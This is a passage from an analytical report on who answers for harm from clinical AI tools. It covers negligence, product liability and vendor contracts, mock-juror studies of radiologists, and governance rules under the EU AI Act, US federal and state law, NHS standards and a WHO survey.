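In *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, the philosopher Giubilini (2025) distinguishes being blameworthy from being answerable. On this view, a person is answerable for contributing to a harm that they had an obligation to prevent, even if they are not to blame for it. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an explanation, because drivers have a duty not to hit people. A hospital and a vendor could likewise owe a patient an explanation even if neither was careless. That would close part of the gap in responsibility, but it would not cover the cost of the patient's long-term nursing care.

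### Who signs and who checks

In the radiology interviews described earlier, most participants gave the clinician "final responsibility" for outcomes. Ganesh and colleagues report that these participants variously cited legal liability, professional norms, duties to patients and vendors' unwillingness to accept responsibility. A few named the hospital or wanted to share responsibility with the vendor. One British clinical scientist thought nobody should be responsible if everyone had acted in good faith. Even participants who were sure at first found the question harder when they considered more autonomous AI.

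They disagreed about who should check a tool's performance over time. Some suggested individual departments, others the NHS or an independent body. One clinical scientist saw little point in planning the work "until someone agrees whose responsibility it is". An American radiologist outside the academic centres said the department lacked resources, so it trusted vendors to report how their own products performed. A moral crumple zone can form in such a department, because its clinicians answer for results that nobody independent is checking.

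The interviews record opinions, not who was blamed after an accident. Radiologists also disagree about who should be legally responsible for harm involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### Three legal routes

The usual claim is that the clinician was negligent. The patient must show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and so caused the injury. Using software does not lower that standard. According to *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, because doctors must verify critical information themselves.

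Clinicians often do not pay damages personally. Under the rule of vicarious liability, employers are generally responsible for their employees' negligence, and many American doctors who are not hospital employees carry their own insurance. Scott, van der Vegt and colleagues (2025), in *Preparing healthcare organisations for using artificial intelligence effectively*, expect responsibility in Australia to stay mainly with staff and, through vicarious liability, with their employers. Clinicians may still face an investigation and a damaged reputation, which their employers cannot take on for them.

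A patient can also claim that the organisation itself was negligent. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted in 1965 that a hospital could be liable for failing to supervise care, and courts in many other states have followed. Hashimoto and colleagues list failures that could count as negligence with AI, such as buying an unreliable tool, neglecting updates or keeping a tool that performs badly. A monitoring plan that nobody followed would be strong evidence for the patient. But patients rarely know such a plan exists, and their lawyers have hardly any case law on medical AI to guide them.

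The third route is product liability, a claim against the vendor. In the United States this is mostly state law, and patients usually have to prove a defective design or an inadequate warning. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Many courts hold that the maker of a medical product meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, so a line of small print on a radiologist's screen can shift responsibility from the vendor to the radiologist. A single missed bleed does not prove a defect, because a tool sold as catching 90% of bleeds will miss one in ten even when it works as described.

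The European Union has made it easier to hold manufacturers liable for harm caused by AI. Directive 2024/2853, which revises product liability rules from 1985, treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for injuries caused by a defect even if they were not careless. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) says they can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while they still control the software. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand counts as its manufacturer, and that the liability covers harm to people but not lost money.

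Patients still have to show a defect, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and Austria's government has not yet sent a bill to parliament. Tools on the market before that date stay under the old rules unless a later update substantially changes them.

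The directive does little for a patient who says the hospital used a sound tool badly, which remains a matter of negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while a leading centre-right member said the EU's AI Act was enough. The AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and the organisations that use AI, and does not give injured patients a general right to compensation.

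### Contracts that move the cost

The contract between vendor and hospital can change who ultimately pays for harm. A disclaimer denies or limits one party's responsibility, and an indemnity is a promise to cover the other's losses. Scott and colleagues describe clauses that exclude the developer's liability by calling a tool merely "assistive" and requiring human judgement every time. Such a clause may describe the intended use accurately, but a vendor that markets the same tool as saving time is relying on clinicians to spend less time checking.

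Suppose a hospital pays $150,000 a year for a tool, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. A patient sues the hospital and wins $3 million, and the court considers the vendor half responsible. Without the limit, the hospital could try to recover $1.5 million from the vendor, but with it the hospital recovers only $150,000 and bears 95% of the cost. The patient did not sign the contract and could sue the vendor directly. But if the hospital has also promised to indemnify the vendor for claims arising from clinical use, it may have to repay whatever the vendor loses.

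A large hospital group can bargain for a higher limit on the vendor's liability or an indemnity from the vendor, but a small hospital will probably sign the standard terms. Individual doctors and nurses usually have no contract with the vendor, so they cannot negotiate. In the EU, the revised directive stops a manufacturer from limiting its liability to the injured person by contract, but companies and hospitals can still agree how to divide the cost of compensation between themselves.

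### One missed bleed, two lawsuits

In an invented case, a 50-year-old comes to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The drug t-PA can dissolve a clot in the brain, but it can be disastrous if the patient is bleeding there, so a radiologist first checks a CT scan. The radiologist reports no bleed, and the patient gets the drug and suffers permanent brain damage. In one version of the case, the AI also misses the bleed, while in the other, the AI flags it and the radiologist overrules it.

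| | AI missed the bleed and the radiologist agreed | AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist overruled it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Exposed if a competent colleague would have seen it | Most exposed, because the record contains a correct warning |
| Hospital | Exposed as employer, or if it failed to test the tool | Exposed as employer, or if the workflow left no time to check flags |
| Vendor | Exposed if the patient can show a defect or inadequate warning | Hardly exposed, because the software was right |

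In a study led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, more than 1,300 mock jurors considered hypothetical malpractice cases. They found radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it, even though the patient's injury and the radiologist's mistake were the same. Bernstein said that missing an abnormality the AI had detected could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI at all, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

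The team then tested whether it matters if the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. In the experiment, described in the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read the version with the overruled flag. About half, chosen at random, were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others were told that the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it. In the single-reading group, 106 of 142 people (75%) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the double-reading group. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but these counts give 41%.

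The participants read a short account alone, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, so the exact percentages would not carry over to a trial. The difference between the groups is still large, and it matters for the balance of power because managers often decide how scans are read. A department that saves time by showing the AI's result first may increase its radiologists' legal risk without asking them. However, reading every scan twice takes more time, and in this case the second reading did not save the patient.

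The researchers worry that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI. Grayson Baird, one of the team, said that if you disagree and are wrong, "this will be used against you". Suppose 50 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 45 of them along with 95 clear scans. A radiologist who correctly overrules all 95 false flags but wrongly overrules two true ones may face two lawsuits. Accepting every flag would avoid those lawsuits, but 95 patients might then go without a drug they needed or wait for another scan. A British participant in Ganesh and colleagues' study had heard of similar pressure from colleagues. After a radiologist found no bleed on a scan that AI had flagged, the treating doctor insisted on a call to a specialist at another hospital in the middle of the night.

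Jurors in the earlier work were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates. Radiologists therefore have a reason to want their hospital to test its tools and publish the results, and to object to contracts that keep error rates secret.

### Does the law discourage unusual advice?

Some legal scholars had feared that doctors would reject AI advice that departed from standard care, because following it would look negligent. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this concern with about 2,000 American adults recruited in March 2020. Each read about a doctor whose chemotherapy dose had harmed a cancer patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times higher, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.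 The analysis used only 1,356 of the answers, mainly because a third of participants failed comprehension checks.

The same team, with others, repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). They added German participants because German judges rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts, while American cases often go to lay jurors. A higher score means a more reasonable decision.

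| Who judged | Followed standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Followed unusual advice | Rejected unusual advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The journal prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on this scale.)

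Every group judged a doctor most harshly for rejecting standard advice. Accepting or rejecting unusual advice made little difference to their judgement. In the 2020 study, people rated following the AI's advice to give five times the normal dose slightly above rejecting it and giving the normal dose. The experiments therefore give little support to the legal scholars' fear, and some support to the opposite worry, that doctors have too much reason to agree with the AI.

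Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a replication, and the pattern is similar, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice was much smaller, at 0.71 points compared with 1.90 in 2020. This does not necessarily mean that the public has become more tolerant, because the two studies recruited from different online panels. All the ratings come from one cancer case in which the patient had already suffered harm, and the German doctors worked at four university hospitals. The experiments do not show whether a hospital reduces its legal risk by buying AI.

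### Proposals for reform

One proposal is to share liability among the clinician, the organisation and the vendor. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* presents shared responsibility as an answer to the responsibility gap, and Hashimoto and colleagues point out that an accident often needs failures at several levels. But sharing liability does not settle how much each party owes. The parties could spend years blaming one another, and an equal split would make a radiologist pay for a threshold that somebody else set. Shares should depend on who controlled the decision that went wrong, so the hospital would need to record who made it.

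A safe harbour would protect clinicians from negligence claims if they followed an approved tool or protocol. This would relieve a doctor who had no practical way to detect an error in it, but it would also reward agreement with AI even more than jurors do, and the injured patient might lose the claim. A better version would protect clinicians based on how they reached their decision. For example, a radiologist who formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result and recorded a reason for disagreeing should be protected whether or not they followed the AI.

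Insurance can pay patients without a search for someone to blame. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways society spreads the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and New Zealand already compensates people for treatment injuries without proof of negligence. A reasonable objection is that a vendor has less reason to improve a tool if a common fund pays for the tool's errors. Higher premiums for vendors with poor safety records would help, but insurers have few AI claims from which to calculate them.

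The most promising proposal is to make the organisation answer to the patient first, since it chose the tool and can change the workflow or withdraw it. This fits the principle that whoever gains power from AI should be the first to answer for it. The patient would have one defendant to sue, and nurses and doctors would be less likely to be blamed for management's decisions. The serious objection is that a rural hospital could be ruined financially by a fault it had no means of finding, and might give up useful tools to avoid the risk. The law could reduce that danger by giving the hospital a right, which no contract could remove, to recover the vendor's share of the damages, and by requiring vendors to carry enough insurance to pay it.

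## Laws, accreditation and national guidance

Liability law usually applies after a patient has been hurt. Legislators, regulators and accrediting bodies also set rules for health organisations to follow before anything goes wrong. These rules affect power inside a hospital by giving some people an argument they would otherwise lack. Managers will find it much harder to overrule a safety officer who wants to delay a popular tool if the law requires a safety assessment first.

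### What the EU's AI Act asks of hospitals

Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, a hospital that uses an AI tool is a "deployer" and the company that makes the tool is a "provider". The Act's strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Most AI medical devices are high-risk because an outside body already has to assess them before sale, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Annex III of the Act also lists high-risk uses, including emergency triage and software that monitors employees' performance.

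*Article 26* of the EU AI Act, published online by the European Commission, sets out what a deployer of a high-risk system, such as a hospital, must do. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". If it has reason to think the tool may endanger people even when staff use it correctly, it must suspend the tool and inform the provider and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces these duties. Employers must also tell affected staff and their representatives before introducing such a system at work.

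The word "authority" in Article 26 could help clinicians a good deal. If a hospital trained a nurse thoroughly in a sepsis alert and then disciplined her for disagreeing with it, that would be hard to reconcile with the article. The same is true of a target like the one reported at naviHealth, which tied staff to the software's estimates. The duty to suspend a dangerous tool also strengthens the position of anyone who wants to switch it off, because an executive who kept it running to save money would be breaking the law.

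Staff gain less from the duty to inform them, since it gives them no right to refuse. However, the AI Act lets member states keep laws that are more favourable to workers, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. German works councils therefore keep their power to withhold consent.

Patients gain least from these rules. A deployer has to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them only if Annex III lists that use. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess how a listed system may affect people's fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Recital 96* names health care among these services. A public hospital would therefore have to tell patients about triage software and assess its effect on their rights, but neither duty covers a sepsis alert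 that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. This is odd, because patients cannot sensibly refuse such an alert. Data protection law may still require the hospital to tell them something.

### Dates and exemptions

None of the duties in Article 26 binds a hospital yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

| Hospital tool | Position under the Act | Duties start |
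|---|---|---|
| Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency | Listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that rates nurses' performance | Listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Sepsis alert or head-bleed flag that an outside body must assess as a medical device | High-risk as a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Ambient scribe that only drafts notes | Usually not high-risk | No high-risk duties |

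The delay happened mainly because companies lacked the technical standards they need to show that they comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its researchers in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. A nurse or safety officer who hoped to rely on Article 26 could instead complain that it will not cover a sepsis alert for another 20 months.

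Some tools may be exempt for much longer, because the duties apply to a system that was on the market before the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole model, including copies sold later. If a vendor first sells a sepsis alert in 2027, a private hospital that buys it in 2029 would have no duties under Article 26 unless the vendor had significantly changed its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and this deadline will probably cover many public hospitals. The exemption gives vendors a reason to put off improvements or describe them as minor.

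A few parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025, it has banned employers from using AI to infer their staff's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nurses on Kaiser's advice lines say that software rated their empathy and tone of voice. Similar software might be illegal in Europe under this ban, although its maker could argue that it measures how nurses speak, not what they feel. Since August 2026, companies have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, which would cover an agent that books appointments. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has set up tools for individuals to report suspected breaches, so a nurse can report one without going through her manager.

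Hospitals also have a duty to train staff in AI, but the July amendment weakened it. They originally had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, whereas now they only have to take measures to support staff's knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. EU legislators gave the burden on smaller organisations as one reason. Staff probably have a lot to learn. Tănase, Zaharia and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Literacy, Governance Readiness, and Adoption Intentions in Romanian Healthcare*, found that 26% of 109 Romanian health workers were familiar with the AI Act, while 70% were familiar with the EU's data protection law. The sample was small and not random, but it included managers, lawyers and IT staff, who ought to know the Act best.

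Authorities will be able to fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching Article 26. Each member state decides whether authorities can fine public bodies, so an order to stop using a tool may be a greater risk to a public hospital than a fine.

In *AI Act deal lands*, the device makers' trade body MedTech Europe explains that it wanted the EU to regulate AI in medical devices through the device laws alone, rather than under the AI Act as well. Makers of industrial machinery won such an exemption, but medical device makers did not. An exemption would have affected hospitals too, because Article 26 does not apply to exempt products and EU device law mostly concerns manufacturers. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements duplicate the device laws and can be limited, but this power does not extend beyond Article 25,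 so it does not affect hospitals' duties. The dispute continues, because the Commission's separate proposal of December 2025 to revise the device laws would again restrict the Act's role.

### The American disclosure rule

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. One of the main federal rules for hospital AI applies to vendors of electronic health record (EHR) software, which the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies. The rule, which ONC (2024) published in January 2024, required these vendors to disclose facts about the predictive tools they supply. When ONC made the rule, certified products supported care in more than 96% of US hospitals, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*.

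From January 2025, vendors had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool. These included who built and funded it, its training data, its performance and its known risks (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks. The disclosures, which ONC calls a "model card", were most useful to committees with no data scientist and little bargaining power. However, vendors could mark some items, including the results of outside validation, as unavailable.

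On 26 October 2026, ONC finalised a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule will end the model card requirement. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the rule takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest takes effect on 1 January 2027. The requirement therefore still applied in early December.

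ONC first proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026) describes this as a significant retreat from the original plan. ONC abandoned more than half of the proposed removals but kept its proposal on model cards. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the vendors, welcomed several of the final changes but did not mention model cards.

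According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC said when it proposed removing model cards that they had no demonstrated clinical utility and that removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Use at the bedside is the wrong test, because a committee needs this information when it decides whether to switch a tool on, though ONC may well be right that few doctors read a model card while treating a patient. A large hospital group can still write the same 31 questions into its contracts, but small hospitals have little power to insist on answers, so the change will hurt them most.

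### The non-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes almost every US hospital. Since May 2025, a rule under this section has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision-support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that using these tools leads to discrimination. The Office for Civil Rights in the Department of Health and Human Services enforces the rule. In judging whether a hospital's efforts are reasonable, it may consider the hospital's size and what the tool's developer disclosed. As a last resort, it can seek to cut off the hospital's federal funds.

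This rule strengthens the position of committee members who want to ask about equity. At the academic centres that Nong and colleagues studied, attention to equity often depended on one person, but now a lawyer has to consider it too. HTI-5 will make the duty harder to fulfil, because EHR vendors will no longer have to provide the model card, which included whether a tool used race, sex or age. Hospitals will still have to find this out.

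A search for sensitive inputs can also miss the most serious problems. The algorithm that used costs as a measure of illness did not take race as an input, so a hospital that checked only the inputs would have approved it. The general ban on discrimination would still have applied, but someone would first have had to discover the discriminatory effect.

### Two state laws

California and Texas place the responsibility for AI on different people. Since January 2025, hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices in California that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so in the message and explain how to reach a human. The rule does not apply if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. State licensing bodies enforce the rule.

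The exemption gives hospitals a reason to have a clinician check each message, which is good for patients if the clinician checks carefully. It also lets a hospital drop the notice by having a tired nurse approve drafts quickly. The nurse is then responsible for the message, and the patient does not learn that software wrote it.

Since September 2025, Texas law has directly required practitioners who use AI to help with a diagnosis to tell the patient and review every record the AI creates. The state's attorney general can seek financial penalties, and licensing agencies can discipline the practitioner. This supports a doctor who says there is no time to check more notes, because a hospital that insisted would be asking the doctor to break the law. But the law does not oblige the hospital to provide the time, and a doctor who gives in risks being penalised or disciplined.

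### NHS safety standards and ambient scribes

The most useful rule in England is a national standard called DCB0160, which predates modern AI and applies to organisations that introduce health IT. A companion standard, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers. Both have a legal basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Under DCB0160, an NHS trust must appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer oversees a log of hazards, such as an AI scribe writing "no chest pain" when the patient reported some, and a written case that the trust has reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

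Even a trust without an AI ethics committee, such as East Lancashire, therefore needs a clinician whose job includes examining an AI scribe before staff rely on it. This officer can base objections on a national standard, not just personal opinion. But nobody outside the trust has to approve the safety case before a tool goes live, and the officer works for the managers who may want the tool.

Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, trusts should complete the safety case and a data protection assessment, and check that the vendor meets NHS standards. A scribe that summarises a consultation, rather than only transcribing it, should be registered as a medical device in at least the lowest risk class. Manufacturers in that class generally declare their own compliance, so registration is weak evidence that a scribe is accurate.

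In June 2025 a national clinical leader wrote to NHS organisations that some vendors were selling AI scribes that did not meet these standards, and warned that organisations using them were taking on the risk. This guidance strengthened managers' position against doctors, because IT and safety staff could cite it to a consultant who had already begun using an app.

### The Joint Commission's certificate

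American hospitals have also gained a private standard. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, launched a certificate in the responsible use of AI for hospitals, critical access hospitals and health systems. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, its standards cover five areas:

- governance
- data management
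- the reduction of risk and bias
- monitoring, evaluation and validation of safety, performance and responsible use
- transparency, education and training

The Joint Commission certifies the organisation, not its AI products. A certified hospital can still use a poor AI scribe, and a vendor cannot use the certificate as proof that its software works. Certifying the organisation makes sense because the same tool can perform differently in different places. Michigan and Emory needed very different alert thresholds for the same sepsis model, and neither hospital could have learned which threshold to use from a certificate for the model.

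The week before, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit body, had released playbooks on policy, organisational structure, resources, the management of a tool from purchase to withdrawal, risk assessment, data, outside vendors and staff training. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), they turn the joint guidance of September 2025 into practical steps for hospitals that want the certificate. Within a hospital, the certificate should help the oversight committee most, because a committee that depends on volunteers can tell the finance director that the hospital will not qualify without staff to monitor its tools.

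The Joint Commission's AI certificate is voluntary, so the hospitals that seek it are likely to be those that already govern AI well. The Joint Commission could reply that a voluntary scheme is the quickest way to test a standard. It evaluates more than 23,000 healthcare organisations, and many hospitals use its accreditation to show that they meet Medicare's conditions. It has not yet made the AI standards part of accreditation, but few of these hospitals could ignore them if it did.

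The cost is a serious problem for small hospitals. If a clinician spends about eight hours a month checking each tool's alerts, a small hospital with five tools needs roughly a quarter of a full-time post for that work, in addition to the time needed to write policies and train nurses. CHAI responds that each organisation should interpret the playbooks in its own context, and that community health centres and regional hospitals were among the more than 100 organisations that helped write them. This flexibility is welcome, but it does not fund the clinician's time. Sharing monitoring across a group of small hospitals would help more.

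Critics also object to CHAI's membership. When the partnership began, the Joint Commission (2025) said that CHAI had 3,000 member organisations, including technology companies and start-ups as well as health systems and patient advocates. In 2024 several Republican members of Congress questioned an earlier plan for CHAI-linked laboratories to test AI products, because large technology companies belonged to the coalition. CHAI's defenders can point out that developers know things about the tools that hospitals do not, and that membership is open to anyone. The conflict of interest is also milder because the scheme approves no products, but it could still affect what the playbooks leave out, such as a demand that vendors let hospitals publish error rates. Such omissions would matter more now that the federal government is withdrawing its own disclosure rule.

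### How many European countries have rules

The EU has its AI Act, but Adib, Letchford and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region*, conclude that governance of AI in health is underdeveloped in the region, which stretches from Iceland to Kazakhstan. Between June 2024 and March 2025, the WHO's European office asked the governments of its 53 member states about their rules on AI in health, and 50 replied.

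| What the country has | Countries, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| A general AI strategy | 33 |
| An AI strategy for health | 4 |
| An agency that monitors AI in health care | 12 |
| A policy on buying, developing and using AI in health care | 13 |
| Ethical guidance that covers AI in health | 14 |
| A policy on how affected people can complain about AI | 5 |
| Liability standards for AI, or guidance on existing ones | 4 |

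Another 13 countries were setting up an agency to monitor AI in health care, but 32 had no policies on AI in health or were unsure whether they had any. Only five countries had a complaints policy. This is the most worrying figure for patients and junior staff, because without an outside route they have to complain to the organisation that chose the tool. Where national rules are missing, hospital executives and vendors have more freedom to set their own.

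Some of the survey answers are inconsistent. Ten countries reported new AI laws specific to health, but only four reported legislation on the governance and oversight of AI in the health sector. Adib and colleagues acknowledge that countries may have interpreted the survey's terms differently. The survey also covers what governments have put in writing, not what hospitals do. The AI Act will apply in the 27 countries of the region that belong to the EU, whatever they answered.

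### Egypt and Tanzania

Health systems with less money may lack both the rules and the means to apply them. *Governing AI-driven digital transformation in public healthcare* (El-Naggar, Al Nashily and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 387 administrators in Egypt's public health service between September 2025 and January 2026, and interviewed 18 officials, hospital leaders and other specialists. On a scale from 1 to 5, the administrators rated the rules on digital health and AI 2.58 on average, and their organisations' governance 2.92. Egypt has had a data protection law since 2020 but has no specific law on AI in clinical decisions.

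A senior health ministry official said that "there is no single authority responsible for overseeing AI adoption in the health sector". Several ministries and public bodies have overlapping powers, so it is unclear who should set standards or check a tool once it is in use. All 18 interviewees described weak IT infrastructure, including outdated systems and poor connections in rural areas. University hospitals rated their infrastructure at 3.12, compared with 2.43 for health ministry hospitals. A strict monitoring law would probably widen this gap, because only the better-equipped hospitals could obey it.

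El-Naggar and colleagues also report that organisations with better governance rated their digital transformation as more successful. The same administrators rated both, so an optimistic respondent would have given both higher scores. The study did not measure how any AI tool performed, and it excluded private hospitals. These limits make its statistics less useful than its account of who lacks authority.

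Tanzania's formal review system covers research but not the tools that hospitals buy. For *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026) interviewed 15 members and 10 administrative staff of ten research ethics committees between October 2023 and June 2024. Fewer than ten of the country's 17 registered committees consistently worked at full capacity. The committees' procedures were not designed for AI, and only one of the 15 members interviewed was an IT specialist. The head of one committee's office said that staff could check that forms were complete, but that judging an algorithm's fairness was "beyond our current capacity".

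The committees had the most trouble after a study was approved. Another office head called it "nearly impossible" to follow AI studies with the resources available. Some committees relied on submission fees, so their income depended on the researchers whose work they judged. Some also needed a higher authority to sign off their decisions. The interviews took place more than two years ago, and committees may have learned a good deal since, but training alone would not solve a shortage of money and reviewers. The committees already depend on outside technical advisers, and each has to find and coordinate its own. One national panel of advisers could serve all 17 committees. It could also review the AI tools that hospitals buy, which don't have to go before a research ethics committee.
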